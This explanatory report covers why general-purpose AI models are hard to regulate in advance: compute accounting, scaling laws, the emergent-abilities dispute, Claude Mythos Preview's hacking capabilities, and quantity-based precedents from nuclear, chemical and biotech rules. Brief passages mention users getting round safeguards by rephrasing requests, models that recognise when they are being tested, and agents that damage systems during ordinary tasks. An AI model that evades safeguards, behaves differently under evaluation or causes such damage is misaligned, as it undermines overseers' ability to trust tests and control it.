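# Regulating AI systems whose capabilities and dangers are unknown in advance

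## What makes a general AI model hard to regulate in advance?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many different tasks and has no single intended use. Companies can build it into many products. The best-known kind are the models behind chatbots, and a single one can summarise a contract and write software. Policy writers use the term "frontier models" for the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

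Rules for a product are usually based on knowledge of what it does. Developers of general AI models learn much of what a model can do only after they have built it, and some of it only after release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper on the subject, calls this the "unexpected capabilities problem", meaning that dangerous abilities can arise without anyone predicting or noticing them. The problem comes from the way developers make these models.

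### How developers make a model

A general AI model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units arranged in layers that each pass numbers to the next. Every connection between units has a strength, or weight. The weights make up almost all of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that the network picks up patterns from examples, and that a training algorithm changes the weights when the network makes mistakes. Programmers do not write rules of grammar or arithmetic into the network.

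Most of a model's training happens in a stage called pre-training. The developer collects a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The network is given a passage and predicts the next token, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. This repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The network learns about subjects such as chemistry or French because doing so helps it predict the next token.

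In post-training, the developer trains the model further on smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as examples of good answers or human ratings of answers. The developer uses this stage to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant and to train it to refuse certain requests. Post-training used to take little computation compared with pre-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers added only about 1% to the pre-training computation of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, they estimate that post-training made up about 20% of the total computation.

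When people use the model, its parameters normally stay fixed, but every answer takes more computation, known as inference compute. A developer can let the model use more of it to write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science. A model's capabilities therefore depend partly on how much computing its user pays for.

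### Counting the computation

The unit for all this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into training a model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual way to estimate it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

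The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass then calculates how to adjust the network. For each layer, it computes how the error depends on the parameters and on the layer's inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives the same derivation layer by layer.

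OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The computation used in training can be estimated as six times the product of these numbers, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports 3.14 × 10^23, because the exact parameter count is slightly below 175 billion. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to do this training.

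The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the network relates the tokens of a passage to one another. Attention takes more computation per token as passages get longer. It accounts for less than 2% of the total for GPT-3's passages of 2,048 tokens, according to the formula in *CWM*, but the omission matters more for models that train on much longer passages. The developer chooses both the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so anyone who has the training plan can apply the rule before training starts.

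### The same recipe with a thousand times the compute

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues built with the same basic design. They trained each one on 300 billion tokens from the same mix of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. The models differed in size and in some routine settings that were changed to suit it, such as the size of each adjustment the training algorithm makes. Training the largest model took about 1,400 times as much compute as training the smallest. The researchers then gave each model 2,000 two-digit addition problems in plain English, each preceded by 50 solved examples, and accepted only exact answers.

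| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Correct two-digit additions |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10^20 | 2% |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10^20 | 4% |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10^21 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10^21 | 5% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10^21 | 9% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10^22 | 12% |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10^22 | 56% |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 100% |

An inspector who read the training plans for the smallest and largest of these models would have found them nearly identical except for the larger numbers in the second, and neither plan would have mentioned addition. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop on GPT-3, similarly compares GPT-3 with GPT-2, which worked in much the same way but was about a hundredth of the size. Participants found it remarkable that the new abilities came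 "merely from scaling" the model and its data.

Examining the training data more closely would not have helped much. When Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, they found only 17. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, suggested that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling answers. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, and the model could still translate a little between the two languages.

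The network's design reveals even less about the model. When Kaplan and colleagues varied a network's shape while keeping the number of parameters roughly constant, a 6-layer network came within 3% of the prediction error of a 48-layer one.

A regulator can predict some things from the process. Average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law, and some abilities improve just as steadily. Scores on a set of trivia questions rose from 7% to 71% across the eight models without a sudden jump. But even the largest model could not restore a word that the researchers had spelled backwards, and a regulator could not have predicted that from its plan either.

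Drugs and machines are easier to regulate than general-purpose AI models because their makers make specific claims that a regulator can test. The maker of a drug names a disease, a dose and a group of patients, and a trial tests whether the drug works under those conditions and what side effects it has. The maker of a crane states the load it can lift. Testing these claims doesn't catch everything, since some side effects appear only after approval and doctors prescribe drugs for other conditions. But the developer of a general-purpose model makes no such claim, and the model might do well at so many tasks that *Frontier AI Regulation* calls exhaustive testing nearly impossible. The paper leaves narrow AI models out of its proposals because they don't pose this problem. If someone builds a model to find the most toxic compounds, the harm is foreseeable from the model's purpose, and a targeted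 rule can address it.

### Three things nobody knows beforehand

A regulator can know a lot about what a model can do, what harm will come of it, or how well the safeguards will hold, and still know little about the other two.

A model's abilities remain uncertain after training. Users keep finding abilities that testers did not think to look for. One early discovery was that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved a model's answers. Customers can also train a released model further on their own data, or connect it to a search engine or other tools, which may let it do things it could not do before. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

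Regulators who know what a model can do still don't know how people will use it. Many abilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both harmful and beneficial ends, such as the ability to find software flaws. Suppose a program copies a visitor's input into a fixed-size space in memory without checking its length. A model that spots the missing check gives the program's maintainer the information needed to fix it. The same finding gives an intruder a way in, because overlong input can overwrite neighbouring memory and may let the intruder run commands on the machine.

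Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent, a system that acts with little human supervision, identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The score would be the same whoever ran the agent. They consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such tools. *Frontier AI Regulation* acknowledges that defenders could gain more if they find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers exploit them. Whether they do depends on who gets the tool first and how quickly organisations install patches, and no test of the model can measure either.

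A model can cause harm even when its user doesn't intend any. An agent may damage a system while carrying out an ordinary instruction, and the less closely people supervise it, the later they will notice. Regulators therefore need to consider how the model behaves as well as what it can do.

Safeguards are the measures developers use to keep a model's abilities from causing harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers and monitoring accounts. Their strength is uncertain because people keep trying to get around them. Users can sometimes still get a forbidden answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how developers layer safeguards across training, release and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. Layering works less well for open-weight models, whose parameters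 anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it, and the developer cannot recall it.

These uncertainties compound one another. A developer may not know whether its model poses the dangers it has to guard against. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though the companies had not established that they could. Nor did anyone have a good measure of how much the need for materials and equipment would still hold a novice back.

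### From compute to capability to risk

A regulator cannot directly observe the risk of a model that does not yet exist, so much AI policy uses training compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for risk. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm, but both relationships are only approximate.

The compute used to train a model predicts its average prediction error well. According to Erben and colleagues, compute predicts average scores across many practical tasks only weakly, and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Regulators care more about particular abilities, such as breaking into computers, than about the average. Training methods can also change a particular ability with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a standard set of mathematics problems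 rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% of the original compute. Size still matters, though, because smaller models that improve in this way still seem less flexible across different fields than larger ones.

The link from capability to risk is weaker still, and Erben and colleagues call it "poorly understood". The risk can change while the model stays the same. The ability to find software flaws is more dangerous while only attackers have it than after defenders have used similar models to repair their systems. Two models with equal scores also pose different risks if one runs on a company's monitored servers and the other is free to download. Erben and colleagues still consider compute the best measure available before release, largely because a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it.

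A regulator has to decide which developers to cover, when their duties begin, and what those duties are. The rules could cover every developer of a general-purpose model or only those above a threshold based on compute or test results. Duties that begin before training give the authorities warning but little to examine, since the model does not exist yet, but by release the developer may have been using the model internally for months. Reporting a large training run takes a developer little effort and gives the regulator notice that a model is coming. Testing addresses what the model can do, and security requirements make it harder to steal. A power to delay release goes much further, and a regulator may have to decide whether to use it before the evidence of danger is clear.

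## Do dangerous abilities appear without warning as models grow?

Developers can predict a model's average error before they train it. They are much worse at predicting particular abilities, including dangerous ones, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about why. Some think certain abilities appear abruptly once models reach a particular size. Others think the abilities grow steadily and the usual ways of scoring tests make the growth look abrupt. The answer affects how much warning regulators can expect.

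### What a scaling law predicts

The usual measure of a model's average error is its loss. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that gave every correct token 14% would have a loss of about 1.97.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out how the loss depends on a model's size and its training data. The models ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

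L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's loss at the end of pre-training, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. A / N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, since a network with few parameters cannot capture every pattern in the text. B / D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model or its data grows.

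The research organisation Epoch AI later checked the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and found that the published values fitted them poorly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents, and their fitting software had stopped too early. They had also reported a margin of error so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is:

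L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Doubling a model's parameters removes about 21% of the loss that comes from its limited size, and no amount of growth brings the total loss below 1.82.

The AI company DeepMind trained two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with about the same compute. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla was the better model. It answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, which was over 7 percentage points better than Gopher. But a forecaster could not have worked out that exam result from the formula, which gives only the 0.03 difference in loss.

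A rare skill hardly affects a model's average loss. Suppose one token in a million depends on knowing how to break into a computer. If a model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, its overall loss would fall by only 0.000005, which is too small to notice. Forecasts of the overall loss also become less certain the further they extrapolate. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their results, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from larger ones.

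### Abilities that smaller models lacked

The dispute about sudden abilities began when Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In practice, they looked for scores that stay close to random guessing over a range of model sizes and then rise well above it. They collected dozens of examples from published results.

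| Ability | Model family | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the working | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Mathematical word problems, with step-by-step reasoning | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers on a test designed to catch GPT-3 out | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
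| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The compute in the last row is about 28,000 times that in the first, so there is no single model size at which a regulator could expect new abilities. Wei and colleagues add that the size at which a given ability appears isn't fixed, because better training data may produce it in a smaller model.

The word-meaning test shows that experts could misjudge what larger models would be able to do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. Brown and colleagues, who had built GPT-3, suspected that its basic design or training method was at fault and suggested trying a different kind of network. Google's PaLM later passed the test using the same kind of network as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute.

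Some training and prompting methods also worked only in large models. Training on tasks phrased as instructions made models worse at new tasks when their training compute was about 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less, but better when it was about 10^23. A developer who tried the method only on a small model would have wrongly expected it to make a large one worse too.

### The case that scoring creates the jumps

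Wei and colleagues had noticed that their evidence might be misleading, because many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, which can hide gradual progress. On six of their tasks, as small models grew, they assigned more probability to the right answers even though their scores stayed flat. But the researchers could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) gave a general explanation of why abilities can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model has the same, independent probability of getting each token right. The probability that the whole answer is correct is the per-token probability raised to the tenth power. At 80% per token, the model gets 11% of answers completely right. It gets 35% right at 90% per token, and 60% at 95%. The per-token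 error has fallen steadily, from 20% to 10% to 5%, but the model has gone from failing most questions to answering most of them correctly.

Small test sets make the jump look sharper. A model with 50% accuracy per token would get about one answer in a thousand completely right, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped in the largest model. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many changes each needed to become correct, the models improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

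The researchers also examined the jumps that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct text exactly. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gives full credit if the model ranks the right option highest and none otherwise. When the researchers rescored the multiple-choice tests for Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks by scoring them more harshly.

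Averaging can have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that a score that mixes easy and hard questions can seem to jump even though the model improves smoothly on each group.

Schaeffer thought the result might remove one worry about large models. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, he said that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

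### What remains after better scoring

Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists did not think the scoring argument fully ruled out emergence. Wei and colleagues had already observed that partial credit could not explain every case, since some of their examples were multiple-choice tests. The Brier score addresses this objection for LaMDA, but it did not remove the jumps everywhere.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared the loss of over 30 models, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with their scores on 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, such as trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start of training as the loss fell. The other four tests were exam questions and mathematical word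 problems in the two languages. On these, the models did no better than chance until their loss dropped to about 2.2, then began to improve.

When the researchers scored the exam questions with smoother measures, the probability that a model gave to the right option still stayed at chance level until the loss reached the same point. The Brier score improved slightly before that, but they argue that this doesn't always reflect progress on the task. They did not repeat the check on the mathematical problems, so their evidence against the scoring explanation comes only from multiple-choice exams. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes with continuous measures, although results from small models may not apply to much larger ones.

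Developers can predict a model's loss, so they could forecast when an ability will appear if they knew its loss threshold in advance. But the figure of 2.2 holds only for one mixture of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, and nobody could have known it before a model crossed it. Du and colleagues conclude that forecasters cannot predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with higher losses.

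Even if scoring methods explained every jump, regulators would still have reason to care about the jumps, because many kinds of harm are all-or-nothing. A program that exploits a software flaw either gives the intruder control or it doesn't. An attacker who must complete 32 steps in a row, each with a 90% chance of success, will get through about 3% of the time, but raising the chance to 99% per step raises the overall success rate to 72%. A smooth score better describes harms that come in degrees, such as scams, where a slightly more persuasive message will probably deceive slightly more people.

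In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the American company Anthropic, completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. The average step count rose moderately, while the share of attacks completed rose from zero to 30%. A regulator needs both measures, because the step count can give warning before any attack succeeds.

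### Attempts to forecast abilities

The simplest way to forecast an ability is to plot test scores against training compute and extend the curve. This fails when all existing models score at chance, because a flat line doesn't show where scores will start to rise. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists several attempts to improve on this method. Some fit more complicated curves. Others first predict the probability that a future model will assign to the right answer, and then convert it into a score. The probability can rise while the score is still flat, so forecasters have a trend to extrapolate.

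*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) uses about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few numbers can summarise a model's general capability. The method assumes that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into this capability. Ruan then fits an S-shaped curve linking general capability to the score on a particular task. Several abilities described as emergent followed such curves and could be predicted from smaller models. Scores on simpler tests also predicted how well GPT-4 and similar models would perform as agents.

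Ruan's result suggests that a jump in a score can still be predictable if the forecaster measures progress by general capability instead of model size. The forecaster still needs data from some models that have begun to improve on the task. If none has, the score could start to rise at almost any level of capability.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a way to estimate when an ability will appear before any model has improved at the task. The researchers train today's weaker models further on examples of the task. Some models that would otherwise fail then show the ability, and with more examples, even weaker models do. By measuring how the number of examples changes how strong a model must be to show the ability, the researchers can estimate when a future model will manage the task without the extra training. Forecasters have to choose the task and collect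 examples of it beforehand, and for a dangerous ability, they have to deliberately train a model to be better at something harmful.

Later training makes all these forecasts harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar compute get very different results because of post-training. The study estimates a boundary close to the best scores, rather than the typical score, that models with a given amount of pre-training compute reach after post-training, and checks whether that boundary changes over time. An upper limit is more useful to a regulator than an average, because a developer or a malicious user will probably try to get the most out of a model. But the estimate would soon be out of date if new training methods kept raising the boundary.

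Forecasts may also look better than they are. The same study cites earlier work in which training models on material similar to the tests made their scores seem easier to predict. The forecaster might then be predicting how well models have been trained for a test, and learn little about how they will perform on unfamiliar work. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* concludes that performance on particular tasks is still hard to predict reliably.

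### The discovery of Claude Mythos's abilities

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and did not release to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. It also reports that the model could write working programs to exploit them, with little or no human help.

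The biggest change was in turning flaws into attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 had already helped find flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, but in several hundred attempts it exploited them only twice. Anthropic then made this a formal test, giving a model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and five attempts per group to use them to run its own code. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos*, a summary of Anthropic's documents, Opus 4.6 succeeded about 1% of the time and Mythos 72%. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version. Almost all the successful attacks relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those.

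On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, the improvement was much smaller, from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to build parts of an attack from separate flaws and join them into a complete one. The AI Security Institute also found a large improvement. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. However, the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders, so it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected organisation.

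Anthropic has said that it did not train Mythos specifically to exploit software flaws. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's security researchers, who called the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible, since repairing a flaw and exploiting it take much the same knowledge. But the training data is private, so outsiders can't check how much of it dealt with security.

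The case is weak evidence that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, so some of the improvement may have come from better methods rather than greater size. It keeps the details of those advances confidential.

Some of it was also foreseeable. The AI Security Institute has tracked hacking skills since 2023 and says they were already improving quickly before Mythos. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks. Opus 4.6 could find flaws in Firefox and get halfway through the simulated attack. Anthropic also saw early signs during training that Mythos would have very strong general capabilities. The company held a 24-hour safety review before allowing widespread internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

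Estimates of the trend in general capability were less precise. Anthropic combines the results of hundreds of tests into a single index and compares how fast the index rises before and after a chosen date. The rate of improvement leading up to Mythos was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on the date chosen. Mythos's score is uncertain too, because few of the tests were hard enough to measure it well. Because the index measures general capability, even a perfect forecast of it would not have shown that the model could break into a browser.

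Anthropic restricted the model because attackers could use the same skills as defenders. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the restriction. The risk assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and it found the risk of catastrophe to be low. Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, in a programme called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). By June 2026, about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Executive Order 14409 followed in the United States.

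### Sudden abilities and unforeseen ones

The dispute about emergence is over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, but a regulator needs to know whether anyone will foresee them. Even a sudden ability can be foreseen. For example, if engineers know that an attack has 32 steps and that models are becoming more reliable at each one, they can expect complete attacks to go from rare to common over a short period.

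An ability that improves gradually can also surprise people if nobody measures it. Models already in use gave better answers when prompted to reason step by step, but this went unnoticed until someone tried such a prompt. Gradual improvement also gives little warning if developers scale up in large steps. The largest GPT-3 model used about 14 times as much training compute as the second largest, and accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 56% to 100%, with no model in between to test.

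For a regulator, being able to predict an ability matters more than whether it develops gradually. If an ability is forecast, software companies can fix flaws and the authorities can arrange tests before the model exists, even if the ability then appears all at once. Sudden appearance matters mainly because it is harder to forecast and leaves less time to act on early results.

The available methods work best for dangers that someone has already identified. For hacking, a regulator could ask developers to report how many steps of an attack their current models complete, as well as whether any attack succeeds, and to train those models further on the task to see what the next model might do. If nobody has thought to test for an ability, there are no earlier results to extrapolate from, and the developer may discover it only by giving the finished model varied and difficult work, as Anthropic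 did in the weeks before it announced Mythos.

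## How are other hazards that grow with quantity regulated?

Regulators of other hazards have long set rules by quantity. They count kilograms of plutonium, tonnes of chlorine or litres of bacterial culture, and impose stricter duties on anyone who has more. Laws that count training compute work in a similar way, and writers on AI policy often cite nuclear rules as a precedent. Three questions help to judge whether such a precedent fits:

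- Does the danger follow from the quantity by a known law?
- Can inspectors measure the quantity?
- Does the dangerous amount stay the same over time?

Nobody knows beforehand how much of a new drug is dangerous, so regulators limit how many people can take it until they know more.

### Enriched uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium weapons. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The same centrifuges can produce the fuel used in most power reactors, which contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium, which typically contains more than 90%.

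The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, classifies uranium by its enrichment, the percentage that is uranium-235. Uranium below 20% is "low enriched" and would need more enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon. Uranium at 20% or above is highly enriched, and the IAEA classes it as "direct use" material. The agency also sets a "significant quantity" for each material, the approximate amount for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

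Inspectors plan their work around these amounts. At each plant, they want to be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing. How soon they need to detect a loss depends on how long a state would take to turn the material into weapon components. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

The 20% line is much closer to weapons-grade material than the percentages suggest. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment as separative work, for which MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives this formula:

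S = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

F is the mass of uranium that enters the plant, P is the mass of enriched product, and W is the mass of the depleted remainder, called tails. Each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream. S is measured in separative work units, and the energy and equipment a plant needs are proportional to it. The table applies the formula to 1 kg of 90% uranium, assuming the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails.

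| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in the process (kg) | Work done so far (units) | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 19 | 137 | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 174 | 90% |
| 90% | 1 | 193 | 100% |

Enriching uranium to 20% uranium-235 takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to the level of ordinary reactor fuel takes more than two-thirds. The early steps remove most of the unwanted uranium-238, so the later ones have little material to process.

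The 20% limit on uranium enrichment was a compromise between safety and reactor performance. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission, written when the United States was preparing to export research reactors. Hafstad considered uranium enriched to 10% safe in any amount. He recommended allowing exports of uranium enriched up to 20% because reactors would lose little performance at that level, but for safety he also wanted to cap the total that any one country could hold. The United States soon dropped the cap, though the 20% limit is still in use. In 1958 the United States also began exporting weapons-grade fuel, and in 1978 it started a programme to reverse this.

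Some experts now think the 20% enrichment limit is too high. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argue that it did little harm while only research reactors used fuel enriched to 10 to 20%, in small amounts. Some new power reactors would each need hundreds or thousands of kilograms of it, so Kemp and colleagues propose keeping fuel for power reactors below 10 to 12%. The American Nuclear Society was unconvinced and objected to the United States lowering the limit on its own. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the US nuclear security agency was planning to ask the National Academies to study the risks. Although the physics has not changed since 1954, a limit that was reasonable for a few small reactors may not be reasonable for a whole industry.

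Nuclear material is relatively easy to measure. Operators record every transfer between defined areas of a plant and take inventory at intervals. Inspectors then compare the records with the inventory and check whether measurement error can explain any difference. But some uranium stays in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure.

These controls work only if inspectors have access. Iran has not let inspectors return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA does not know the exact location of one enrichment plant Iran had declared, or whether it contains nuclear material. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's estimate of an Iranian uranium stockpile,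 440.9 kg, dates from the day the bombing began. The agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size or location.

### Hazardous chemicals

The European Union regulates chemical sites under the Seveso III directive, named after an Italian town where a factory accident released dioxin in 1976. The directive sets two threshold quantities for most hazardous substances.

| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
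|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Methanol | 500 | 5,000 |
| Petrol and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) requires an operator that reaches the lower tier to notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also draw up an emergency plan for the site and submit a safety report, which for a new site is due before construction or operation begins. The authorities must prepare an emergency plan for the surrounding area. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years.

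With these thresholds alone, an operator could store a dozen poisonous substances, each just below its own limit, and escape the rules. The directive prevents this with an addition rule. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the results:

q₁ / Q₁ + q₂ / Q₂ + q₃ / Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here each q is the quantity of a substance on the site and each Q is its threshold. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below the lower-tier thresholds of 10 and 50 tonnes, but 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, so the site is covered. With the upper-tier thresholds, the sum is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, so only the lower-tier duties apply.

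The operator does this calculation separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, so a poison and an explosive don't count towards the same total unless one of them has both properties. It must use the largest quantities likely to be present at any one time, so it can't avoid the rules by emptying its tanks before an inspection. If a substance has no official classification but could cause a major accident, the directive requires the operator to treat it provisionally as part of the most similar category on the list.

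The danger of a chemical depends fairly predictably on its quantity. Engineers can use toxicity tests and models of how gases spread to estimate how far a release of a given size would cause harm. The thresholds are round numbers, and 9 tonnes of chlorine can still kill people, but inspectors can check how much a tank holds. The thresholds also stay valid for a long time, because chlorine is as poisonous now as when the directive was written. Authorities mainly have to revise the list when they learn more about a substance.

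The directive covered 11,776 sites in 2018, according to the European Commission. A later Commission review (2025) found fewer than 22 major accidents a year from 2019 to 2022, with less damage than before. The figures do not show how much of this was due to the directive, and the Commission still reports problems with inspections and with testing emergency plans.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, for example by putting a human gene into a bacterium. In the early 1970s nobody knew whether organisms carrying it would be dangerous. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

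They agreed to match the precautions for each kind of experiment to its estimated risk. They also listed a few experiments that nobody should attempt yet, including growing more than 10 litres of organisms whose new DNA could make harmful products.

The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the research it funds, and they still include the 10-litre threshold. The 1994 edition (Federal Register, 1994) has a separate category for experiments with more than 10 litres of culture. The category includes work that needs only the lowest level of containment, according to a summary from Middle Tennessee State University (2026).

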